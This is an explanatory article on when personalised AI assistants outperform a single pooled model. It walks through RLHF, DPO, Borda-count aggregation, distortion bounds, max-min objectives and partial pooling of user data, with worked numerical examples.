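# When personalising AI assistants is justified over pooled training

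## The choice between one assistant for everyone and assistants fitted to users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies train partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Companies usually pool everyone's judgements and fit one model to them. Personalisation instead makes the assistant's answers depend on who is asking. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two imagined users who ask, "What's your view on genetic editing technology?" One wants clinical figures, a frank statement of what remains uncertain about off-target effects, and a detailed account of the risks. The other would rather hear that gene editing works like "a smart eraser" for mistakes in DNA and that doctors are still checking its safety. Both preferences are reasonable, and a cautious answer somewhere between them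 suits neither user especially well.

Those two answers differ mainly in how they explain things. The difference is deeper in another of the survey's examples, "What happens after death?", where one user wants biology and the other wants Christian scripture. How far an assistant should accommodate such differences is a separate question from whether it can. For both kinds of difference, the developer has to decide whether to fit one assistant to everybody, one to each group of similar users, or one to each person. Fitting each assistant to fewer people makes its answers more likely to suit them, but leaves less data to train it on.

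### How preference training works

The standard procedure for training an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, fine-tunes it on good example answers, and then asks people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing responses is much easier than writing an ideal one. They take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that some 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. When a participant asked who the South African president was, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such positions can change. The participant preferred the second answer, as most users probably would.

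The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), called the reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

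The reward model scores responses, whereas the policy is the model that writes them. In the last stage the developer adjusts the policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, and β sets how strongly this difference is penalised. The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from the first stage. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses unlike any that people compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

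A shortcut came from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, usually abbreviated to DPO. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

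Z(x) is expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

The developer can now fit the policy directly to the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

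The reward in these formulas depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the user. As Liu and colleagues observe, this assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences. DPO builds the same assumption into the policy. When people disagree, training produces a compromise that some of them may dislike.

### Pooled, per-group and per-user training

If the value of a response can differ between users, the reward must take the user as an input. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write this reward as r(x, y, u), the value to user u of response y to prompt x. They define the aim as finding a policy for each user that maximises that user's average reward.

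Pooled training ignores the user, u, and fits one reward model, or one assistant, to everybody's data. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), developers often also settle disagreements by majority vote before training. Pure per-user training fits a separate model to each person, using only that person's comparisons. Per-group training sorts users into types and treats everyone within a type as having the same preferences. It reduces to pooled training when there is only one type, and to pure per-user training when each person has their own type.

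Fitting assistants to groups is attractive because most individuals leave too little feedback to learn from. The groups can be based on traits such as age or nationality, though Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) object in *LoRe* that ready-made categories overlook the variation within each group. Groups can also be temporary. Xie and colleagues give the example of people using a therapy chatbot, who may all want it to act like a helpful therapist during the conversation but have few other preferences in common.

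However, answers can be personalised without separate training. Dong and colleagues also describe a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, with a user identifier attached to each prompt. It can learn what users have in common and still return different scores for different users.

### How personalisation reaches the user

Personalisation methods differ mostly in where they store the user-specific part, and one option is the model's weights. Keeping a complete fine-tuned copy for every user is too expensive, so developers tend to freeze the model and train adapters, small add-on modules with less than 1% of its parameters. The result can still overfit to scarce personal data or lose general abilities. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, add that ordinary training typically takes thousands of data points, far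 more than one user is likely to supply. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, find that companies mostly fine-tune for segments of users or specialist domains rather than for individuals.

A cheaper place is a short list of numbers inside the reward model, the user vector. In LoRe, and in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, which they call PReF, all users share a small set of basis reward functions φ₁ to φ_J, and user i differs from the others only in the weights w:

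r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · φ₁(x, y) + … + w_iJ · φ_J(x, y)

Suppose, with invented figures, that one basis function scores answers for technical detail and another scores them for plain language. The clinical answer about gene editing scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, and the eraser answer scores 0 and 2. For a user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the rewards are 1.8 and 0.2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 83% chance that this user chooses the clinical answer. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the chance is 23%. When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only the weights.

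Basis functions learned from real data come without labels, so Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name theirs afterwards and got descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal". Other systems obtain the vector differently. PAL places each user at an ideal point in a space of preferences and scores a response by its distance from that point, while VPL feeds a user's past comparisons through an encoder network that outputs the vector.

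A user vector changes scores, and something else has to change the text. Reward-guided decoding does this as the model writes. At each step the system takes the base model's most probable next tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks the token v with the highest value of

log π(v | x, text so far) + λ · r_u(v | x, text so far)

The first term favours fluent continuations and the second favours what user u likes, with λ setting the balance. *PAD* (2024) uses a similar scheme, which needs no policy training for new preferences. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that only this kind of adaptation scales, because reinforcement learning for 1,000 user groups would take orders of magnitude more computation. However, the system must evaluate rewards throughout generation, and a reward model trained on whole responses has to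 score unfinished ones. Best-of-N sampling avoids the second problem by generating several complete responses and returning the highest-scoring one, but it is slow.

The last place to personalise an assistant is the prompt. In-context personalisation gives the model information about the user without changing its weights. Sampson and Bogen describe several versions already in products: details that users type themselves, earlier messages that the software adds without showing them, standing instructions in the account settings, and a long-term memory of summaries that the system retrieves in later sessions. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users and what they look up, and that Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code saves notes on their preferences and feedback. The main technical constraint is the context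 window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

### What personalisation has to beat

Whether any of this pays depends heavily on what one compares it with. The natural measure is welfare, the average over users of how good their responses are by their own preferences. The gain from personalisation is then

gain = welfare under personalisation − welfare under the best pooled model

Personalised models should be compared with a pooled model. Some evaluations instead compare them with a model that never saw the preference data, so the measured gain includes what pooled training would have achieved by itself. Bose and colleagues simulated users with sharply different tastes and tested how often each method predicted the preferred response. An off-the-shelf reward model, with no training on these users, was right 77.3% of the time, the pooled model 86.4%, and the personalised methods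 PAL and LoRe 85.7% and 93.8% respectively. PAL gained 8.4 points over the off-the-shelf model but nothing over the pooled model. LoRe gained 16.5 points over the off-the-shelf model, but pooled training accounts for 9.1 of those points.

A personalised model's lead over a pooled model is also poor evidence for personalisation if the pooled model is weakly fitted. Rezk and colleagues report that they could not reproduce LoRe's advantage over pooled training using its released code. On PRISM, their pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of choices and the best personalised method 74.3%, with overlapping margins of error. The pooled model used by Bose and colleagues, a single linear layer on frozen features, predicted only 62.5%. The two teams' figures are only loosely comparable because they divided the data differently.

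The best single model for everyone is occasionally one without preference training. Rezk and colleagues scored a base policy on its own, with guidance from a pooled reward model, and with guidance from a personalised one. On summaries of Reddit posts, their largest base policy ranked the preferred summary higher in 64.6% of pairs when unguided and in 60.3% when guided by a standard pooled reward model. A personalised assistant should therefore be compared with the best model that a developer could serve to everyone, which will usually be a pooled one.

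Tests on real people also need to compare personalisation with pooled training. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers judge personalised answers against GPT-4o's default answers, and the personalised version won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). GPT-4o is a strong baseline because OpenAI had already trained it on general preferences, but the test did not include a model fitted to the volunteers' pooled choices. If most of the volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, shortening answers for everyone would have produced some of those wins. Their simulations did include a pooled model. Compared with that model, their personalisation method, PReF, had a win rate about 10 points higher on an augmented version of PRISM and over 25 points higher on a dataset they had built around opposing tastes.

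Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, uses a better baseline, which is to always serve the single model with the highest average utility across users. A router that chose among several models' responses using only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline, rising to 65% when it also used the user's preferences. The prompt-only router is also a single policy for all users, so only the gain from 54% to 65% depends on knowing the user. Both win rates are predicted from estimated preferences, so they are weaker evidence than users' own judgments would be.

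The possible gain from personalisation is also limited. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between the pooled model's performance and the consistency of users' own choices, and they doubt that this consistency exceeds 0.9 for humans. If a pooled model already predicts 85% of choices, even the most elaborate personal model could add perhaps five percentage points. Personalisation can also make answers to some prompts worse even when it helps on average. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) addresses this during training by also generating an answer to each question without the user's profile and rewarding use of the profile only where it improves on that answer.

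Personalised assistants beat the best pooled model only if several conditions all hold. Users must disagree enough that the best response for one is wrong for another. The developer needs enough data on each user or type to tell a preference from noise. The system must assign new users to the right type, or they will get responses suited to someone else. The data for each type must cover the kinds of prompt those users will later send. Better predictions of what users like must improve the responses they receive. The benefit must outweigh any errors and flattery that tailoring introduces. It must also exceed what the developer could gain by adapting only the style and keeping the substance the same for everyone.

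## What users lose when one model serves conflicting preferences

Pooled training produces a compromise that gives some users worse answers than they could have had. Part of that loss is unavoidable with a single model. The rest comes from how training combines people's preferences, and a developer can reduce it without personalisation. The case for personalisation depends on distinguishing these two losses.

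### What pooled training optimises

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study users who belong to types, where each type makes its choices according to its own Bradley–Terry model. In one of their examples, two equally common types value three responses to a prompt as follows:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
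| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

A pooled dataset records only how often each response wins across both types of user. Response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, and response 2 beats response 3 in 52.0%. If a single Bradley–Terry model described these users, response 1 would beat response 2 about 55% of the time, but it wins 49.8%. Although each type follows its own Bradley–Terry model exactly, no single set of scores reproduces all three percentages. More data would not help, because a single Bradley–Terry model has the wrong form for a mixed population.

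Training still returns a set of scores, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what they mean. They proved that pooled preference training ranks responses by their Borda count, a well-known voting rule:

Borda count of y = average, over alternatives y′, of P(y preferred to y′)

P is the chance that a randomly chosen user prefers y, and the average is over the alternatives that the dataset pairs with y. The result holds because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts a win rate for each response equal to its win rate in the data. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. Shirali and colleagues adapted the result to DPO, which, given enough data, gives the response with the highest Borda count the largest increase in probability relative to the reference model.

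A win rate depends heavily on how many people prefer a response and much less on how strongly they prefer it. A reward gap of 3 gives a 95% chance of winning, so a gap of 10 can add at most five percentage points. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imagined chatbot for college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while low-income students lose information they may need to afford college.

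Borda counts also depend on which alternatives the developer samples. In the three-response example, suppose responses 1 and 2 appear equally often. If response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives, DPO ranks response 2 first. At 4%, it ranks response 1 first, because response 1 does better than response 2 against response 3, and comparisons with response 3 are now more common. The users' tastes are the same in both cases, and even unlimited data would not remove the effect. Noisier user choices can also reverse the ranking, even when the underlying rewards stay the same.

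To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, then varied how often each option served as an alternative. The Borda ranking could change in 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change in 136 (9%). In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Survey options are a loose stand-in for chatbot responses, but the figures suggest the problem is fairly common, though far from universal.

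A better algorithm cannot recover the average reward from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this for users who always choose the response they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice. Suppose one user in ten prefers response 1 by 10 points, and everyone else prefers response 2 by 0.22 points. Response 1 wins about half of its comparisons, and its average reward is 0.8 points higher than response 2's. If the preferences are reversed, so that the small group strongly prefers response 2, response 1 still wins about half the time, but its average reward is 0.8 points lower. A developer who doesn't know which user made each choice cannot tell these two populations apart.

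### Separating poor aggregation from the need to personalise

Shirali and colleagues also give an example about the length of summaries. Three equally common types value short, medium and long summaries like this:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

DPO ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward. Types A and C mildly prefer it to the short summary, and together they narrowly outweigh type B's strong preference for short. Against the long summary, the mild preference of types B and C narrowly outweighs type A's strong preference for long. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion".

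Serving everyone the medium summary gives an average reward of 1. Serving everyone the short one, or everyone the long one, gives 4/3. Serving each type its favourite gives (4 + 4 + 1)/3 = 3. The total shortfall of 2 therefore has two parts:

aggregation loss = best single response − response that pooled training ranks first = 4/3 − 1 = 1/3

personalisation gain = each type's favourite − best single response = 3 − 4/3 = 5/3

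A better way of combining preferences could recover the 1/3 with one model for everyone, but only personalisation can recover the 5/3. If a developer compared a perfectly personalised assistant with one that always gave DPO's top choice, the measured improvement would be 2, and a sixth of that could be achieved without personalisation.

The aggregation loss of 1/3 assumes that the model always serves its top-ranked response. Medium ranks first by a tiny margin, with a Borda count of 0.502 against 0.499 for the other two when the dataset samples all three lengths evenly. A model trained using DPO with a typical β of 0.1, from a reference model that produces each length equally often, would choose medium only about 36% of the time. Its average reward would be about 1.21, or 0.12 below the best single response.

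The balance between the two parts can also be reversed. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of users slightly prefer one response to another, valuing them at 1 and 0.5. The remaining 10% find the majority's choice offensive and value it at −10 and the alternative at 0.5. DPO ranks the offensive response first. The table also includes this case and a variant of the summary example in which types A and B value the medium summary at 3 instead of 1.

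| Case | DPO's top choice | Best single response | Each type's favourite | Aggregation loss | Personalisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary lengths | 1.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Summary lengths, better medium | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Offensive response | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

In the offensive case, most of the loss disappears once the developer picks the right single response. Each user in the majority loses half a point, and the minority avoids something it hates.

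All these sums depend on the substantial assumption that a point of reward is worth the same to everyone. A Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently someone chooses. A user who chooses consistently between two summaries will therefore seem to have more at stake than one who wavers, even if the difference matters equally to both.

### How bad the aggregation can get

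Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on the aggregation loss. They use a measure from the theory of voting called distortion:

distortion = the largest value, over all possible user populations, of (average utility of the best single policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, training could produce a policy with only half the average utility of the best single policy. The analysis assumes that each user has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each response x, and chooses x over y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how decisively people choose. The main bounds also assume unlimited comparisons and a policy flexible enough to treat every prompt separately.

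Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

The proof uses a small minority that greatly values one response and a large majority that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so no method can find the valuable one except by luck.

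If the policy is free to move any distance from the reference model, standard RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at most D(s)², and for very decisive users at least roughly s. Nash learning from human feedback does better. It looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, and its distortion never exceeds D(s), the best possible guarantee. Some values show how the bounds grow:

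| s | Chance of choosing a perfect response over a worthless one | D(s), best possible guarantee | D(s)², upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Decisive users make the problem worse because someone who nearly always picks the better response reveals little about how much better it is.

RLHF does worse when the policy must stay close to a reference model, as it does in practice. Its worst-case distortion then grows at least exponentially with s, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never produces. The training data therefore contains very little information about how the other two responses compare with each other, although the policy can effectively choose only between those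 two. This case requires training comparisons that differ greatly from the reference model's output. Whether RLHF does as badly when they match is an open question.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in ordinary populations. In the summary example, rescaled so that utilities run from 0 to 1, s = 4 and the upper bound for DPO is 4.3, but the actual ratio is 1.33. Distortion compares a method with the best single policy, so it measures only aggregation loss. Even a method with a perfect distortion of 1 would achieve none of the personalisation gain of 5/3.

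### Improving the pooled model

The problem comes from anonymous comparisons, so the obvious remedy is to record something about who made them. The version that needs the least information links pairs of comparisons by the same annotator. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can use these pairs to estimate how much a reward gap varies between users and correct DPO for that variation. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved the policy away from the bland middle option and towards the responses with the highest average reward.

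With more information an exact method exists. Suppose every type judges the same pair of responses. The chance that all of them choose response 1 is the product of their individual chances, and under the Bradley–Terry model

P(all choose 1) / P(all choose 2) = exp(sum of the types' reward gaps)

The developer can therefore infer the total reward gap, and so the average, from the unanimous cases, but has to discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style method that finds the best single policy in the limit must discard these comparisons.

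The unanimous method was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium text. Ordinary DPO ranked test pairs in agreement with the true average reward 67.4% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the unanimous version. Reward models agreed 89.6% of the time with ordinary training and 93.9% with the unanimous method. Simulated users will judge the same pair repeatedly until they all agree, but asking real people to do this would be expensive.

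A more practical option is to train a reward model for each type of user, average their scores, and use the result to relabel the training data. The developer then has most of the components needed for personalisation but uses them to build a better common model. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives a related reason to keep preferences separate for as long as possible: training a model towards one fixed weighting of goals makes it less adaptable when those goals vary or change later.

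### When disagreement matters little

The personalisation gain is zero whenever one response is best for every type, however much the types disagree about the other responses. If all three types in the summary example liked medium best, the developer would have no reason to treat them differently, even if they disagreed about whether short was better than long.

A good compromise also reduces the gain from personalisation. In the variant where types A and B value the medium summary at 3, each still has a different favourite, worth 4. Serving medium to everyone leaves each of them only one point worse off, so the personalisation gain falls from 1.67 to 0.67. That gain might not outweigh the effort of finding out who belongs to which type, or the harm done by mistakes.

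One model can sometimes serve users who want different things with almost no loss to anyone, because their preferences are compatible. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews for two simulated groups. The majority, 80% of users, wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length. The minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about sentiment. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. But a review can easily be both positive and short, and a single model trained with a different objective wrote reviews that were both. Almost all of the minority's loss was therefore aggregation loss, which came from how training combined the two groups' preferences and not from the groups sharing a model.

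Whether personalisation is justified depends on how much each type of user loses under the best available compromise. The proportion of prompts on which annotators disagree is a poor guide to this loss.

### Stable disagreement and noise

Annotators also disagree because they are tired, misread a response, or barely prefer one response to the other. This noise does a pooled model little harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the random errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, pooled training ranks responses by their true average utility. Collecting more data solves the problem, whereas a model fitted to each user's errors would learn mistakes that don't reflect what the user prefers.

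A developer cannot separate noise from real disagreement using one anonymous judgement per person. Suppose users split evenly between two responses. Each half may favour a different response by four points, or everybody may be indifferent. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, provided they judge afresh each time. About 96% of the divided population would give the same answer twice, compared with 50% of the indifferent one. Personalisation can work only if a user's past choices predict their later ones.

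Even stable disagreement in a dataset can come from the instructions annotators received rather than from differences between users. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained a model to predict a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single score, and measured how much of the variation the response explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and only 0.53 for the two combined. The extra conflict in the combined data came from the different instructions, so giving each annotator a personal assistant would not reduce it, but telling the reward model which instruction applied would.

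Datasets differ in how much their users disagree, as Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, found. Standard DPO uses one fixed β, which determines how sharply a difference in reward translates into a choice. MixDPO treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution from the comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = average over β of σ(β · reward gap)

If everyone expresses preferences about equally strongly, the learned distribution should become narrow. Its variance fell quickly during training on Anthropic HH but stayed higher on PRISM, the 75-country dataset, and Community Alignment, another dataset designed to include varied values. Imai and colleagues found this difference in both of the small language models they trained.

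The win rates show a similar but less consistent pattern. On PRISM, one of the models beat a version without preference training 51.1% of the time after DPO, and 59.6% or 62.3% after MixDPO, depending on the type of distribution. On Anthropic HH, MixDPO raised the win rate from 69.3% to 71.7% with one type of distribution but lowered it to 58.2% with the other. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, so these win rates do not directly measure what users thought.

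MixDPO still produces one model for everybody and does not identify individual users, so its improvement on PRISM is further evidence that better pooling can recover some of what users lose when they disagree. As Imai and colleagues acknowledge, MixDPO measures only how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality. It cannot represent two people who want opposite things, which may explain why Anthropic HH looks uniform by this measure even though Siththaranjan and colleagues found a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in it.

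Whether people's preferences differ in direction matters most for personalisation, and this too depends on the domain. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated individual preferences in four datasets. People disagreed about what they wanted in trolley problems and in the chatbot responses of the Community Alignment dataset. When deciding who should receive a kidney or donated food, they mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt. If two people differ only in strength, the same response is best for both, so neither gains from personalisation.

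### Protecting the users who lose most

A model's average performance can hide how badly it serves a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues demonstrated this by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42.0%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

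Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, keeps a single policy and changes its goal. The method sorts annotators into groups, fits a reward model to each, and then looks for the policy that maximises

the lowest average reward of any group − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each training step, MaxMin-RLHF finds the group that does worst and adjusts the policy in its favour. On one pair of simulated groups, its model beat the base model 57.5% of the time by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second's. Pooled training on data with a ten-to-one imbalance between the groups scored 55.1% and 45.1%. However, MaxMin-RLHF learned from equally large groups, so much of that difference comes from the imbalance. Pooled training on balanced data scored 56.0% and 52.0%, and on two other pairs of groups its results were within three points of MaxMin-RLHF's. With only 50 test prompts, differences that small are weak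 evidence that either method is better.

Shirali and colleagues object that preference data do not determine the max-min policy. Adding a constant to all of one type's rewards leaves that type's choices unchanged, but it can change which type counts as worst off. In the original summary example, max-min serves everyone the medium summary, the only choice that gives each type at least 1. Adding 5 to all of type C's rewards makes them 5, 6 and 5. Type C can then no longer be worst off, so max-min alternates evenly between short and long summaries, which gives types A and B an average of 2 each. Both sets of rewards fit the data equally well. The average reward does not have this problem, because the constant raises every response's average by the same amount.

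Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid the objection, and they regard equal weight per user as the natural choice. A developer can still use max-min by measuring each user's gain from a common reference point, but the result then depends heavily on which point the developer chooses. In the summary example, if the reference point is the reward from picking one of the three lengths at random, the max-min policy is to pick at random, because no policy makes all three types better off than that. Max-min is therefore a reasonable goal for someone who can defend a particular reference point, such as the answers users get today.

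Wojtowicz and colleagues used the choices of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators to calculate how much each would gain or lose compared with a model that chose between the two available responses at random. Both pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare left some people worse off than random choice, which means that better aggregation alone would not protect everyone.

They then required that nobody fall below a set level of welfare. This removed the harm but lowered average welfare, which fell further as they raised the minimum. Most of the loss came from adjusting the common model to accommodate a few people, which made it suit the rest less well. The calculation describes each person's tastes with just 15 features and selects between existing responses, so its figures are only a rough guide to what a deployed assistant would do. Still, personalisation is probably most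 useful for those few people, because an assistant could serve them separately without making everyone else's answers worse.

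## How much data is needed to learn each user's preferences

Even when a single model serves some users badly, a developer still has to learn each user's preferences, often from a handful of choices. A pooled model draws on everyone's data, so chance has little effect on it. But its estimate for any one user is off by however much that user differs from the average, an error called bias. A model fitted to one user's data alone avoids this bias, but when that user has made few choices, its estimates will partly reflect chance rather than the user's preferences. Personalisation improves on pooling only if it removes more error from bias than it adds from chance.

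### When separate training beats pooling

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, worked out where the balance lies. Federated learning trains models on data that stay on people's own devices, but the statistical problem is the same as for a chatbot's users. Suppose m users have N observations between them, so that each has about N/m. The paper measures heterogeneity by

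R² = average, over users, of ‖w_i − w̄‖²

where w_i is the set of model parameters that would suit user i best and w̄ is the average of these sets. The error for a user is how much worse a trained model predicts than that user's ideal model would. Ignoring constants, the two simplest methods have errors of order

pooled training: R² + 1/N

separate training: m/N

Pooling therefore has the better guarantee when R² is below order m/N, and separate training does when R² is above it. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can achieve a smaller order of error than the better of these two. Another method might halve the error, but it cannot make the error shrink at a faster rate as data accumulate. A developer can use this result without knowing R² by training both kinds of model, testing them on held-out data and keeping the one with the lower error.

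The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point, and that users have similar amounts of data. Neither assumption holds for language models. A neural network's loss has many low points, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same answers, so R² is a poor measure of how much their users disagree. The amount of data per user varies widely, because some people use a chatbot all day and others once a month. The constants also matter in practice, as Chen and colleagues warn, because a developer would notice a threefold difference in error.

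The theory fits best when a developer keeps a language model's internal features fixed and learns only how to weight them. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes logistic regression, the case that Chen and colleagues use to prove their lower bound. With d weights to learn, the error of separate training rises to order d · m/N. If users differ a little in every weight, R² also grows with d, so the threshold stays roughly the same. If they differ in only a few ways, separate training wastes most of each user's data on relearning what all users have in common.

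### Mixing a user's data with everyone's

The constants are easy to calculate when the developer estimates only one number for each user, such as their preferred level of detail. Suppose the developer has 15 noisy readings from each of many users, with a noise variance of 1, and the users' true values vary around a common mean with variance R². Averaging one user's readings gives a mean squared error of 1/15, or about 0.067, whatever R² is. Using the common mean for everyone gives an error of about R².

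Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate for user i = w · (user i's average) + (1 − w) · (everyone's average)

If σ² is the noise variance and n the number of readings per user, the expected error is w² · σ²/n + (1 − w)² · R². The best weight, and the error it gives, are

w = R² / (R² + σ²/n)

error = R² · (σ²/n) / (R² + σ²/n)

| R² | Pooled error | Separate error | Best weight on the user's own data | Partially pooled error |
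|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 13% | 0.009 |
| 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 50% | 0.033 |
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 82% | 0.055 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.067 | 94% | 0.063 |

When R² is 0.067, pooled and separate estimates are equally good, and averaging them halves the error. At any other R², the improvement over the better of the two is smaller. So in this example, the constant factor that the theorem leaves out is at most two.

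Partial pooling also handles unequal amounts of data. With R² at 0.067, the best weight on a user's own average is 12% for a user with 2 readings and 91% for a user with 150. Using only pooled training or only separate training for everyone would serve one of these two users badly.

The same idea works for whole models. FedProx, a method that Chen and colleagues also analyse, trains a model for each user but adds a penalty for straying from a common one:

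user's loss + (λ/2) · ‖w_i − w_common‖²

Setting λ to zero gives separate training, and a very large λ gives pooling. In the example above, with half the squared error as the loss, the penalty puts a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the user's own data, so λ = 1 is best when R² is 0.067. For moderate heterogeneity, Chen and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for FedProx than for choosing between pooling and separate training. They suspect that the guarantee is weaker because of a limit in their proof, and that FedProx is optimal.

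A similar calculation shows roughly how many comparisons this takes. Suppose the developer wants to know how often each user prefers the shorter of two answers, and the average across users is 50%. If users' rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a user's own record becomes a better guide than the population average after about 5 comparisons. With a standard deviation of 10 points it takes 24, and with 5 points, 99. Halving the differences between users roughly quadruples the data needed to detect them. A developer can therefore learn strong, simple preferences from a few comparisons, but subtle ones may never be worth the effort.

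### Why groups can help

Grouping users is another way of trading bias against noise. The total variation splits into two parts:

R² = variation between groups + variation within groups

A model for each group removes the error from differences between groups but keeps the error from differences within them. Suppose R² is 0.20 and each user again supplies 15 readings. If the variation within groups is only 0.05, per-group estimates have an error of about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for pooling and 0.067 for separate estimates. If the groups predict preferences poorly, so that 0.18 of the variation lies within them, the error is 0.18 and the developer would do better to estimate each user separately.

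Even the good groups only match partial pooling towards the overall mean, which also has an error of 0.05 here and needs no groups. Combining the two methods, by pulling each user's estimate towards the mean of a good group, reduces the error to 0.029.

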